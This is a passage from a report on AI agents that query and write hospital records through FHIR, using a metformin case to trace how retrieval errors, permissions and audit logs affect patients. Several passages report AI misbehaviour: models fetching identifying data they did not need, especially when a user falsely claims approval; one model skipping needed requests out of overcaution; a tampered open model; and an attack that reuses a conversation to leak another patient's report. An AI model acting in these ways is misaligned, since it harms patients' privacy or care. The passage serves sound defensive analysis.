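The hospital's freedom to choose an application does not settle Keeler's objection. Suppose Jane Doe's hospital approves an outside agent to review her metformin, order a repeat creatinine test and refer her to a kidney specialist. If Epic's interface lets the agent read results and create orders but not send referrals, a person will have to send the referral. The number of connected apps doesn't show how often this happens, because a connected app may still lack access to a function it needs.

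### Operating the screens instead

Some developers work around the missing functions by having software use Epic's screens as a person would. The software typically runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a server. It opens the chart, reads the screen, clicks or types, and checks what appears next. Older versions, known as robotic process automation, follow a fixed script. A language model can instead choose each click based on a picture of the screen.

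Keeler argues that using the screens sometimes gives an agent access to more of a task than the programming interfaces do. In the referral example, the agent could open the same form a doctor's assistant uses, and the hospital would not have to wait for Epic to build a new function.

Howard accepted that robotic process automation is sometimes useful, but said that direct connections are generally better where they exist because they can be faster and cheaper to run. They also make mistakes easier to detect. When an agent creates an order through FHIR, the server returns a success code or an error. Software that operates the screen has to work out from the display whether the order was saved, and a new layout or unexpected pop-up could make it click the wrong button.

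A hospital could use direct connections where the necessary functions exist and operate the screens only for the remaining steps. Before buying an agent, the hospital should ask the developer to run the whole task in a test copy of the hospital's record system and identify every step that depends on the screen.

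## How can an error reach the patient, and what catches it?

In a hospital, a model's wrong answer can lead to a wrong prescription unless software or a person catches it first. Hospitals rely mostly on clinicians to catch these errors. But in several recent studies, doctors accepted many of a model's mistakes, and careful checking can use up the time the tool saves. Clinicians also miss a lot when they search a chart by themselves, so an imperfect tool could still be an improvement.

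### From an empty search to a prescription

This example changes two facts in the metformin question of 16 March. Jane Doe's creatinine on 12 March was 2.4 mg/dL instead of 1.8, which gives an eGFR of about 22, so under the US label she has to stop the drug. The laboratory also sent the result with only its own code, CREA, so the Observation has no LOINC code. An urgent care doctor ordered the test, and the clinician now asking about her metformin doesn't know about it.

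The model finds last June's eGFR of 41, then searches for newer creatinine results under 2160-0. The server returns an empty Bundle, and the model writes:

> Her latest eGFR is 41, from 9 June 2025 (obs-4410). She has had no kidney tests since then. She takes metformin 1000 mg twice daily (mr-88, m14), which is within the US limit, so she can continue.

The numbers match the record and all the links work, but the second sentence is false. The search showed only that no recent result had the code 2160-0. An agent tested by Lee and colleagues made the same mistake with a respiratory rate. Here, the clinician renews the prescription for 90 days, and Jane Doe keeps taking a drug that her kidneys can no longer clear properly.

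| Stage | What goes wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory feed | The result arrives with a local code only | Software that flags codes it can't match to LOINC |
| Search | The search for 2160-0 finds nothing | A tool that searches every creatinine code the hospital uses |
| Answer | "Not found" becomes "not done" | A rule that blocks the answer unless there is a recent result |
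| Reading | The clinician believes the answer | A look at the results screen, which lists creatinine by name |
| Renewal | The clinician signs | Software that compares the dose with kidney function |
| Pharmacy | The pharmacist dispenses the tablets | A pharmacist who can see her results |

The first three checks are the most useful because a developer can build them once and use them for every patient. A hospital can also look for missing codes before they cause harm. For example, nearly everyone who takes metformin should have had a creatinine test, so if the tool finds no test for a fifth of these patients, its list of codes is probably incomplete.

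The later checks may fail for the same reason as the search. If the dose-checking software also searches for code 2160-0, it will miss the result too. Two checks that each miss half of all errors together let a quarter through if their failures are unrelated, but half if they always miss the same ones.

### Kinds of reading error

| Error | How it could happen | Possible harm | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
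| "Not found" reported as "not present" | The hospital stores a penicillin allergy as an Observation, and the model searches only AllergyIntolerance | A doctor prescribes penicillin | Search both places and state what the search covered |
| Wrong patient | The model opens the chart of another Jane Doe | Treatment based on someone else's results | Let the application set the patient id, not the model |
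| Outdated medication list | A doctor told her to stop metformin, but nobody changed the prescription's status | A renewal restarts the drug | Ask her what she takes |
| Wrong unit or date | The model treats last June's eGFR as current | A dose too high for her kidneys | Show the unit and date beside every value |
| First page only | The server lists the oldest results first, and the tool stops after 100 | The newest result is missing | Have the software fetch every page |
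| Data at another hospital | The urgent care clinic belongs to a different organization | The test appears never to have happened | Name the organizations whose data the search covered |

The most dangerous errors tend to look reasonable. An outdated eGFR of 41 looks ordinary in a 67-year-old with diabetes, so the clinician has no reason to check the date.

If a medication list is outdated, the model can retrieve and report it accurately and still be wrong. Better search tools won't fix a mistake in the record itself, and the patient or her pharmacy may be the only source of the right answer.

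### How often do clinicians notice?

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

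Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

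| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First choice of diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians who got flawed advice were about 29 percentage points less accurate on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left the physicians worse off than no advice would have.

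The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment which suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. Radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

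Clinicians also reject good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw a model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong switched 64.3% of the time when the model was right, and those who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. They used the advice with some judgement, but made the wrong choice about a third of the time in each situation.

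These studies are simulations, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in real consultations. The researchers compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and found no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. This is some reassurance about wholesale copying, but the researchers didn't plant errors, so we can't tell how many the doctors would have caught.

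### How long does checking take?

A clinician who wants to be sure that a summary is complete has to read the record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) timed general practitioners as they read simulated records of ten visits each. The median time was 7 minutes 8 seconds, in a health system where a standard appointment lasts 10 minutes. GPT-4 summarized a record in 16 seconds, but the summary saves no reading time if the doctor then reads the whole record to check it.

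In practice, doctors check selectively. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. The physicians had only the record for some patients, and for the others they also had a model's summary with references to the original notes.

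| | Record alone | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Both differences could be due to chance. When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so less often for questions about reasons to avoid a certain class of heart drugs (27.6%) and about diuretic doses (51.7%), where a mistake could directly affect treatment. Physicians who relied more on the summary worked faster, so most of the time saved probably came from not opening the chart.

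This did not make the answers worse, since the summaries were mostly right. It would have mattered if a summary had left out last week's creatinine. In Duke's trial of Scout, staff were told to verify their work and still saved 3.6 minutes per task, which suggests a good tool can leave time for some checking. Neither study measured what happens when the tool fails.

Review can work well when the reviewer already knows the content. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just seen the patient can recognize a wrong word from memory, but a doctor who asks a model about an unfamiliar patient's kidney function has nothing to compare the answer with.

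### Why omissions are harder to spot than false statements

Omissions are harder to check for than false statements. If the model writes that the creatinine was 1.2, a clinician can check it by opening that result. But the clinician might have to look through all 9,000 resources in an average chart to confirm that an answer leaves nothing out.

Omissions also seem to be more common than invented statements. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a study that found invented statements in 2 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger study of AI-written notes, which examined almost 13,000 sentences and reported rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. In that study, 44% of the hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

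Clinicians may not be looking for omissions. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with eight clinicians. All eight brought up hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about missing information until the interviewer asked. All then agreed that it was a significant problem.

Roberts and colleagues distinguish facts that the search fails to return from facts that the model receives but leaves out. Software can catch the second kind of omission by comparing the answer with the retrieved data. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for summarizing FHIR records, proposes such a test, with a checklist that includes allergies, medication status and recent laboratory results. But Jane Doe's creatinine was never in the retrieved data, so an answer without it would pass.

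The checklist can still help if the application shows it to the clinician. A line that reads "Creatinine since June 2025: none found" draws attention to a gap that is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph. The clinician might then remember that a patient on metformin should have had the test.

Checking the answer can't reveal everything the search missed. Roberts and colleagues argue that the only complete solution is to read the whole record, which defeats the purpose of the tool. But a hospital can estimate how often the tool misses something important by having staff read a sample of, say, 100 charts in full and list the facts each answer should have contained. The sample would have to include long charts and patients from different clinics, because searches are most likely to fail on these.

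AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, have a similar problem. *One note in three* (2026) tested three deployed scribes on simulated consultations and found a verified failure in a third of the notes. The failures were concentrated in areas such as allergies, medications and identity, where the clinician who signs the note is the only remaining check. The study did not measure how many of these failures a clinician would notice when reading at normal speed.

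### What source links can and cannot show

Links to the record are the usual protection against false statements. They make checking quick, but Roberts and colleagues note that users seldom follow them. Even a clinician who opened every link in the incorrect metformin answer would find only correct data.

| Statement in the answer | What its link can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
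| "Her latest eGFR is 41, from 9 June 2025" | The value, the date and the patient | Whether there is a newer result |
| "She takes metformin 1000 mg twice daily" | A doctor prescribed it | Whether she still takes it |
| "She has had no kidney tests since then" | Nothing, because there is no resource to open | Whether the search used the right codes |

For statements like the third, the application could link to the search instead of a resource. The clinician would see that the model searched for creatinine under LOINC code 2160-0 from 9 June 2025 onwards and got no results. Most doctors don't know these codes, so a plain description such as "searched 1 of the hospital's 3 creatinine codes" would be more useful.

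Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their study to judge whether the model's sources supported its answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

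The physicians reasonably gave weight to the sources. On questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The harm came from cases where the sources seemed to support a wrong answer.

The numbers in that comparison are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad sources at random. Physicians who were already unsure might have been more willing to see the sources as supporting the model. The sources were guidelines, textbooks and case reports, not entries in a patient's chart. But links to a chart could plausibly have the same effect, because a genuine result from last June seems to support the advice to continue metformin.

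### Three levels of permission to write

An error in the model's answer can affect treatment only if a clinician acts on it. If the model can also write to the record, how much a human is involved depends on what the hospital allows the model to do.

| Level | For Jane Doe | What has to happen before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The answer recommends repeating the creatinine test | A clinician decides and writes the order |
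| Draft order | The model fills in the order and saves it as a draft | A clinician reads and signs it |
| Direct order | The model creates an active order | Nothing, if the automatic checks pass |

In FHIR, the second and third levels can differ by a single word. A laboratory should not act on a test order with the status "draft", but the status "active" authorizes it to proceed. A hospital should therefore enforce the difference in software rather than rely on an instruction in the prompt. For example, it could give the model a tool that can only create drafts.

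The hospital systems with published evaluations produce only answers, draft notes and lists of patients for review. MIRA prescribed directly and had good results for medication safety, but Ferber and colleagues tested it only in a simulated record system.

A clinician may approve an error in a draft that they might have noticed if the model had only made a suggestion. To act on a suggestion, the clinician has to open the ordering screen, choose the drug and enter the dose, and may notice a problem while doing so. In a draft, the model has already made those choices, and the clinician only has to approve them.

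### Checks on an order

The first automatic check is **validation by the server**, which tests whether a resource follows the rules of FHIR and of any profile the hospital uses. Consider this draft renewal:

```
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "draft",
  "intent": "order",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Metformin 1000 mg tablet" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/p210" },
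  "dosageInstruction": [ { "text": "1 tablet twice daily with meals" } ]
}
```

Suppose a model writes a prescription that has every field FHIR requires, but the patient id is p210 instead of p201. If the hospital has a patient with that id, the server can accept the order. Validation can catch a missing field or an invalid status, but not a prescription for the wrong person. The application can prevent this mistake by filling in the patient id from the open chart and not letting the model change it.

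**Drug alerts** compare a new order with the patient's other drugs and allergies, and sometimes with laboratory results. They depend on the same data as the model. Software that reads AllergyIntolerance resources won't warn about a penicillin allergy recorded only as an Observation. Record systems may run these alerts in the ordering screen, so an order sent through the FHIR server could bypass them. A hospital should test this by sending an order that ought to trigger an alert, such as metformin for a test patient with an eGFR of 22.

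After a model writes to the record, the software should confirm that the order exists, because models sometimes describe an order in a note without creating it. It can query the FHIR server, as Liu and colleagues did to grade their agents, and compare the saved drug, dose and frequency with what the clinician approved.

Confirmation also helps prevent duplicate orders. If the connection fails just after the server saves an order, the agent gets no reply and may send the order again. The software should search for the first order before it retries. FHIR's optional conditional create feature also lets the server ignore a request if a matching resource already exists.

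**Reversing** an error is easy in the database but sometimes impossible outside it. Software can change the status of a blood test order to "revoked" or a prescription to "cancelled", and should keep the old version so people can see what happened. Changing the status may be enough if nobody has drawn the blood yet. But if Jane Doe already has the tablets from a metformin renewal, cancelling it in the record doesn't recover them, and the pharmacy may need a separate message to stop further refills.

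A hospital can use this to choose permission levels. A repeat creatinine test costs little, does little harm if unnecessary and is easy to cancel before it is done, so it would be a sensible order to let the model place directly first. A change to an insulin dose can hurt the patient within hours, so it should stay a draft even if the model makes fewer mistakes with insulin than with blood tests.

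### When many drafts arrive

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of drafts grows. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, 100 drafts would take seven and a half hours. Orders are shorter than notes, but a clinician who has to approve dozens between appointments is unlikely to check each one against the chart.

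*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for almost a year as software drafted replies to patients. The software wrote a draft for every incoming message, although 80% of the messages never received a reply. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and each unused draft was one more item to look at.

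Doctors might spend more time editing an AI draft than they would need to write the message themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The researchers studied 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and compared AI drafts with real replies.

Approval also catches fewer errors than it seems to. Suppose a model drafts 100 orders a day, two of them are wrong, and clinicians correct about 30% of the errors, roughly the rate in Biro and colleagues' study. They would still sign about 1.4 wrong orders a day on average. The catch rate could be even lower because errors are rarer in this example than in the study, where more than a fifth of the drafts had them, and a clinician who has seen 49 good drafts in a row may read the fiftieth less closely.

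The hospital can reduce the reviewing load on clinicians by having the model draft only what someone has asked for. It can also sort the drafts, so that routine blood tests go into one list and any new drug, changed dose or missing kidney result requires a separate decision. A record that a clinician signed every order shows that the review took place, but not that it catches errors. To measure that, the hospital could add known errors to drafts in a test system and count how many of the errors clinicians catch.

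### Is the clinician's own error rate the right comparison?

Rejecting a tool because it sometimes misses a result in a chart may seem unfair, since patients are better off with it if a clinician working alone would miss more. There is good evidence that clinicians miss a lot.

In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (2014), Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues gave 116 trainee doctors ten minutes to review the record of an invented intensive care patient. The record contained 14 safety problems, and on average the trainees recognized about 39% of them. Only 21% noticed that an antibiotic dose was wrong for the patient's kidney function, a problem much like Jane Doe's with metformin. Medical students did no better in a later randomized study, *Electronic charts do not facilitate the recognition of patient hazards*, finding a median of 4 of 12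 hazards in the electronic chart of a patient with diabetes.

These figures aren't comparable to the models' benchmark scores, because the participants were students and trainees, some had only ten minutes, and nobody told them what to look for. Direct questions, such as whether a patient's kidneys work well enough for a certain drug, are much easier to answer. In the heart failure study by Verma and colleagues, physicians who used the record alone answered about 12% of such questions incorrectly.

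People also make errors when they record data. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5% of the values from routine data collection in a radiation oncology test set did not match a later manual review. When a model's answer differs from the reference answer, the reference may therefore be wrong.

Direct comparisons give mixed results. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries of 70 simulated records and 12 in the doctors' summaries, and they thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important. GPT-4 hallucinated once, writing that a doctor had raised a patient's metformin dose because the patient's diabetes was getting worse, when it was actually because the patient had tolerated the lower dose.

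Physicians did better in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a comparison of ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning:

| Average errors per record | Physicians | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.68 | 1.45 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Fabrications | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| All errors | 1.38 | 2.31 |

The small difference in fabrications could be due to chance. Most of the gap came from omissions, the errors a clinician would find hardest to notice when reviewing the model's record.

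The standard should not be perfection, but comparing a model alone with a clinician alone leaves out how the tool changes what clinicians do. A physician who would have found the creatinine result on the results screen might not open that screen after the model reports no new tests. A hospital also cannot assume that a clinician and a model together will do better than either alone. Medical Economics reports that a review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

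It is better to compare clinicians with and without the tool on the same charts. The heart failure study and Duke's trial both did this and found no clear loss of quality. They are the strongest evidence that such a tool can be safe enough for reading charts, although both were small and neither could measure rare, serious errors. There is no similar trial of clinicians approving a model's orders.

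Even if a tool and a doctor have the same error rate, their errors can affect patients differently. In Stephenson and colleagues' study, different trainees missed different problems, so a second doctor would often have caught what the first one missed. A tool with an incomplete code list misses the same codes every time. If one clinic produces 5% of a hospital's creatinine results and sends them all with a local code that isn't on the list, the tool will miss only 5% of the hospital's creatinine results, but every one from that clinic.

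Such an error is also easier to correct. Once someone discovers that the clinic uses CREA, a developer can add the code to the tool's list, and the next search will find Jane Doe's result. By contrast, trainees who took a second test after feedback on what they had missed raised their score from about 40% to 63%, but still missed more than a third of the problems.

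## What should the model be allowed to read, and how is that enforced?

To answer the metformin question, the model needs Jane Doe's date of birth, sex, prescriptions and laboratory results, but not her psychiatric notes or any other patient's chart. A hospital can set many of these limits with SMART on FHIR, the standard applications use to log in to a FHIR server and receive limited permissions. Tight limits protect privacy and reduce the damage from a mistaken query or hostile text in the record, but a model that can't read enough may give dangerous advice.

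### How SMART on FHIR grants access

Before anyone can use an application, its developer has to register it with the hospital's record system. HL7's *SMART App Launch* then sets out these steps for each launch:

1. The clinician logs in to the record system, opens Jane Doe's chart and starts the assistant. The record system opens the application's web page and passes it the FHIR server's address and a code for this launch.
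2. The application sends the launch code back with a list of scopes, which are the permissions it wants.
3. The record system grants or refuses the request under the hospital's rules, and may ask the clinician to agree. If it grants the request, it sends an authorization code that usually expires within about a minute.
4. The application exchanges this code for an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key.
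5. The application sends the token with every FHIR request. The server checks that the token is still valid and that its scopes cover the requested data.

For the metformin question, the reply in step 4 might look like this:

```
{
  "access_token": "secret-xyz",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "launch patient/Patient.r patient/Observation.rs
            patient/MedicationRequest.rs patient/Medication.rs",
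  "patient": "p201"
}
```

This token lasts one hour, the longest lifetime HL7 recommends. The record system may also issue a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token with the same permissions or fewer. The application should add the access token to each request after the model has written the request, so the token never appears in the prompt.

SMART does not update the application if the clinician moves to another chart. The clinician could then read an answer about one patient while looking at another's record, so the application should show the patient's name beside every answer. A resource can also link to a different server. HL7 warns applications not to send their access token there, because someone could steal it, so a tool that automatically follows references needs to check which server each one points to.

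### A narrow scope and a broad one

A scope specifies whose data the application can access, the type of resource and the permitted actions. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for the actions create, read, update, delete and search.

| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| How it looks | `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | `user/*.cruds` |
| Patients | Jane Doe only | Everyone whose record the clinician can open |
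| Data | Her laboratory results, including creatinine | Every type of resource the clinician can access, including notes |
| Actions | Read and search | Read, search, create, change and delete |

The narrow scope doesn't give the model enough data to answer the metformin question. The model would find Jane Doe's creatinine but not her prescription or the date of birth it needs to calculate her eGFR, so the application would also have to request the other three resource types. HL7 notes in a draft of the standard that some record systems may not release every linked resource under a patient scope, so the developer should check that the server returns the separate drug record, Medication m14.

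The laboratory filter can also hide results. FHIR does not require an Observation to have a category, so a creatinine result that arrived through a v2 feed without one would fall outside the scope and the server would leave it out. The model might then get the same empty Bundle as it would for a test that nobody ordered.

The asterisk in the broad scope covers every resource type, including any that the hospital makes available later, such as genetic data. HL7 advises developers not to use it merely for convenience. For an assistant that answers all kinds of questions about one chart, `patient/*.rs` may still be a reasonable compromise. It lets the model read everything available about Jane Doe but doesn't let it open another patient's chart or write to hers.

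Scopes work less well when an application needs a selected group of patients. In Mandel and Diaz's *Launch Context* (2020), a discussion on the FHIR community's chat forum, Josh Mandel explained that SMART could not grant access to a list of patients. An application that needed three charts had to get three tokens or use a scope that covered every patient the clinician could see.

### Why limits belong in the server

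Suppose the application has a `user/` scope and the model misspells a filter:

```
GET [base]/Observation?pateint=p201&code=2160-0
```

A server that ignores filters it doesn't recognize would return creatinine results for every patient the clinician can see. If the model instead wrote the id p210, it would get another patient's results. With a `patient/` scope tied to p201, neither mistake could expose anyone else's data. As with draft orders, the tool can also fill in the patient id. The tools in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* require a patient id in each call, so an agent that writes the id itself could get it wrong on any call.

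An instruction such as "only read what you need" is a weaker limit because the model can fail to follow it. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested five models on clinical tasks with synthetic records. The models could call a tool that returned information identifying the patient, but most of the analysis covered tasks that did not require the tool. The study varied how strict the instructions were and how the request was worded, and some requests included a false claim that someone had approved the access. The table shows how often models called the tool unnecessarily.

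| Model | Weakest instructions | Strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.8% to 96.9% | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Strict instructions clearly helped. But when users falsely claimed to have approval, the first three models still called the tool in 43% to 76% of cases across the three levels that restricted access, compared with about 1% or less when users made a plain request.

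Under the strictest instructions, 48% to 93% of the unnecessary calls by these three models left no identifying information in the final answer, so a hospital that checks only the answers would miss those calls.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee also tested a check that runs before the tool and blocks unnecessary requests. They used 1,356 unnecessary and 3,832 necessary requests from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| What checks the request | Unnecessary requests allowed | Necessary requests blocked |
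|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule was perfect because it used the researchers' own labels for the tasks. The two models also received the criterion behind those labels, so they would probably make more mistakes in a hospital. A fixed rule would still suit routine tasks such as metformin renewals, where the hospital can list the necessary data in advance.

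### The clinician's permissions or the agent's own

With `patient/` and `user/` scopes, the agent uses the clinician's permissions. According to Health Intersections' *#FHIR DevDays* (2019), these scopes cannot give an application any access that its user lacks. An agent can also have its own account, which SMART calls a backend service. The account uses `system/` scopes, and the hospital decides which data it can reach.

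| | Clinician's permissions | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Charts it can reach | At most those the clinician can open | Those the hospital has assigned to the account |
| Work without a user | Only with permission for offline access | Yes |
| Main risk | The agent inherits unnecessarily broad access | Staff use the agent to see charts they can't open |
| Good use | Questions about the open chart | Overnight screening of many patients |

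When Jane Doe's doctor uses the assistant, it is safer to give it the doctor's own permissions. If the assistant had its own account with access to every record in the hospital, a receptionist who couldn't open Jane's laboratory results might get them by asking the assistant. To prevent this, the application would need its own check on each user's permissions, and one mistake in that check could expose every chart.

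An agent that uses a clinician's permissions can still have too much access. Many hospitals let clinicians open far more charts than they need on an ordinary day, in case of an emergency. A doctor has time to read only a few of them, but an agent could search thousands in minutes. The agent should therefore get only a small part of the clinician's access, usually the chart the clinician has open.

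An agent with its own account can also work for a particular user. Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR*, a vendor's design for connecting agents to records, has the server verify the identities of both the agent and the user, apply the user's permissions and record both names. It warns that developers often authenticate only the agent, so the server can't tell which user made the request. A US government guide, *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, also recommends tying requests to specific users, agents and organizations, but says standards for agent identity and delegation are still evolving.

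Agents may keep working long after a user has left, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out in a discussion of permissions for MCP. SMART offers online access, which lets an application renew its token while the user is logged in, and offline access, which lets it keep doing so after the user logs out. Answering the metformin question takes less than an hour, so the assistant doesn't need offline access.

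### Reading little and reading enough

Suppose Jane Doe also takes dolutegravir, a common HIV drug that slows the removal of metformin from the body. Her eGFR is already close to the limit for metformin, so dolutegravir makes her current dose riskier. If the hospital hides HIV data from the model, the model will retrieve her kidney results correctly but miss the interaction. Hiding psychiatric data could cause a similar error with lithium, a bipolar disorder drug that can build up to a harmful level if a patient starts taking ibuprofen.

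The case for letting the model read this data is strong when the model is helping with treatment. The doctor may already have permission to see the data, and may assume that the assistant has checked every drug. Lee, Banerjee and Lee note that US privacy rules exempt treatment from their general requirement to use only the minimum necessary information. A stricter limit on the model can therefore be the hospital's own choice.

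Limits can also make a model too cautious. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 never requested identifying information unnecessarily, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only privacy violations. But under the second-strictest instructions, it skipped 15.4% of the requests it needed to make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of access limits should count wrongly refused requests as well as prevented attacks.

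But patients can lose a job or a relationship if their HIV or psychiatric data leaks, and those who fear a leak may stop telling their doctors the truth. Most questions about a chart don't require this data. When models in the experiment fetched identifying information they didn't need, their answers were not clearly more complete. This is weak evidence about sensitive diagnoses, though, because a patient's other prescriptions might affect a drug dose and their name doesn't.

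Hiding a condition completely is also hard. If the hospital removes Jane Doe's HIV diagnosis but leaves dolutegravir on her medication list, the model can infer the diagnosis. If it removes the drug as well, the model can't check for interactions with it. Her notes may mention both, and a filter based on resource types or codes won't find every mention in free text.

For treatment questions, a hospital should probably let the model read the patient's full medication list and restrict notes more tightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's access to what its current task requires, adjusting that limit as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorization for anything more. The model could start with access to medications and test results, and need the clinician's approval to open a psychiatric note.

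If the hospital hides some drugs from the assistant, ordinary drug-interaction software could check the full list and return only a warning. This would keep the drug's name hidden, although the warning might reveal something about it. At the very least, the answer should state that the assistant could not see all of the patient's medications, so that the doctor knows to check the rest.

### What an audit log has to record

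SMART leaves audit logs to the hospital. A log entry such as "the assistant searched Observations at 10:42" would not help a reviewer learn why the model missed the latest creatinine. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes this as an action that the log covers but nobody can reconstruct. It proposes measuring separately how many important actions appear in the log and whether each entry contains enough detail to reconstruct the action.

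For one of the searches in the metformin question, a useful entry might look like this:

```
time:      2026-03-16 10:42:07
user:      Dr. Lopez
agent:     chart assistant, version 3.1
question:  q-7714 (metformin renewal)
patient:   p201
request:   Observation?patient=p201&code=2160-0&date=ge2025-06-09&_sort=-date
returned:  obs-5531, version 1
to model:  value, unit, date, status
```

The version number matters because the laboratory may correct the result later. The last line is needed because the server's log shows only what left the server, and a program may have passed on just one of 500 Observations. To reconstruct the exchange, the hospital needs the application's log as well as the server's, along with the prompt, the answer and the model's version. These logs contain private data, so the hospital has to restrict access to them too.

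Hospitals also use access logs to look for snooping, such as an employee opening a neighbor's chart. Agents make snooping harder to spot because one question can produce many entries. If 100 clinicians each ask three questions a day and each question takes five searches, the log gains 1,500 entries a day. A longer task can take 40 or more tool calls. An alert based on search counts might flag a doctor who asked one complicated question and miss an employee who asked one simple question about a neighbor.

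Responsibility is also less clear. If the agent opens the wrong chart, the log could make it look as if an innocent clinician had snooped. An employee who deliberately asked about a neighbor could blame the agent. If the log names only the agent, the hospital may not know whom to ask.

To deal with this, the hospital could group the agent's searches by question and save the clinician's exact words. Software could then check whether the patient had an appointment with that clinician or was on their ward. A patient scope would also help, because it would limit the agent to the chart the clinician had opened, and the record system already logs when someone opens a chart.

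### Where the data go

When the model runs outside the hospital, the application sends Jane Doe's data to another company's computers, and copies can remain in several places. An agent may send the same data several times because the application usually includes earlier tool results in each request to the model.

| Place | What may remain |
|---|---|
| The application | Questions, answers, tool results and logs |
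| A search index | Copies of notes |
| The model provider | Prompts and answers |
| An outside tool | Whatever the agent sent, such as a drug name |

How long the provider keeps data depends on the contract, the product and its settings. The hospital should find out how long each copy lasts, who can read it, whether the provider may use it for training, and whether deleting a conversation in the application also deletes the provider's copy. A provider that promises not to train on the data may still keep it for some time.

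Conversation history can also expose one patient's data to someone using another patient's chart. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, examined a medical report application with synthetic patients. The application reused a single conversation for different requests, so an attacker could obtain another patient's report. Starting a new conversation for each request prevented this attack.

The application can also send the model only the data a task needs. The kidney calculation uses only Jane Doe's age, sex and creatinine, so a tool could send "67, female, 1.8 mg/dL" and leave out her name, hospital number and exact date of birth. Notes are harder to de-identify, because unusual events or dates may identify her even without her name.

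A hospital can keep the model provider from holding a copy of its data by running a smaller model on its own computers, but the application's logs and search index still need protection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that someone may have tampered with an open model in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal, so the hospital has to check where the model came from and who has changed it.

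### Text that a model may mistake for instructions

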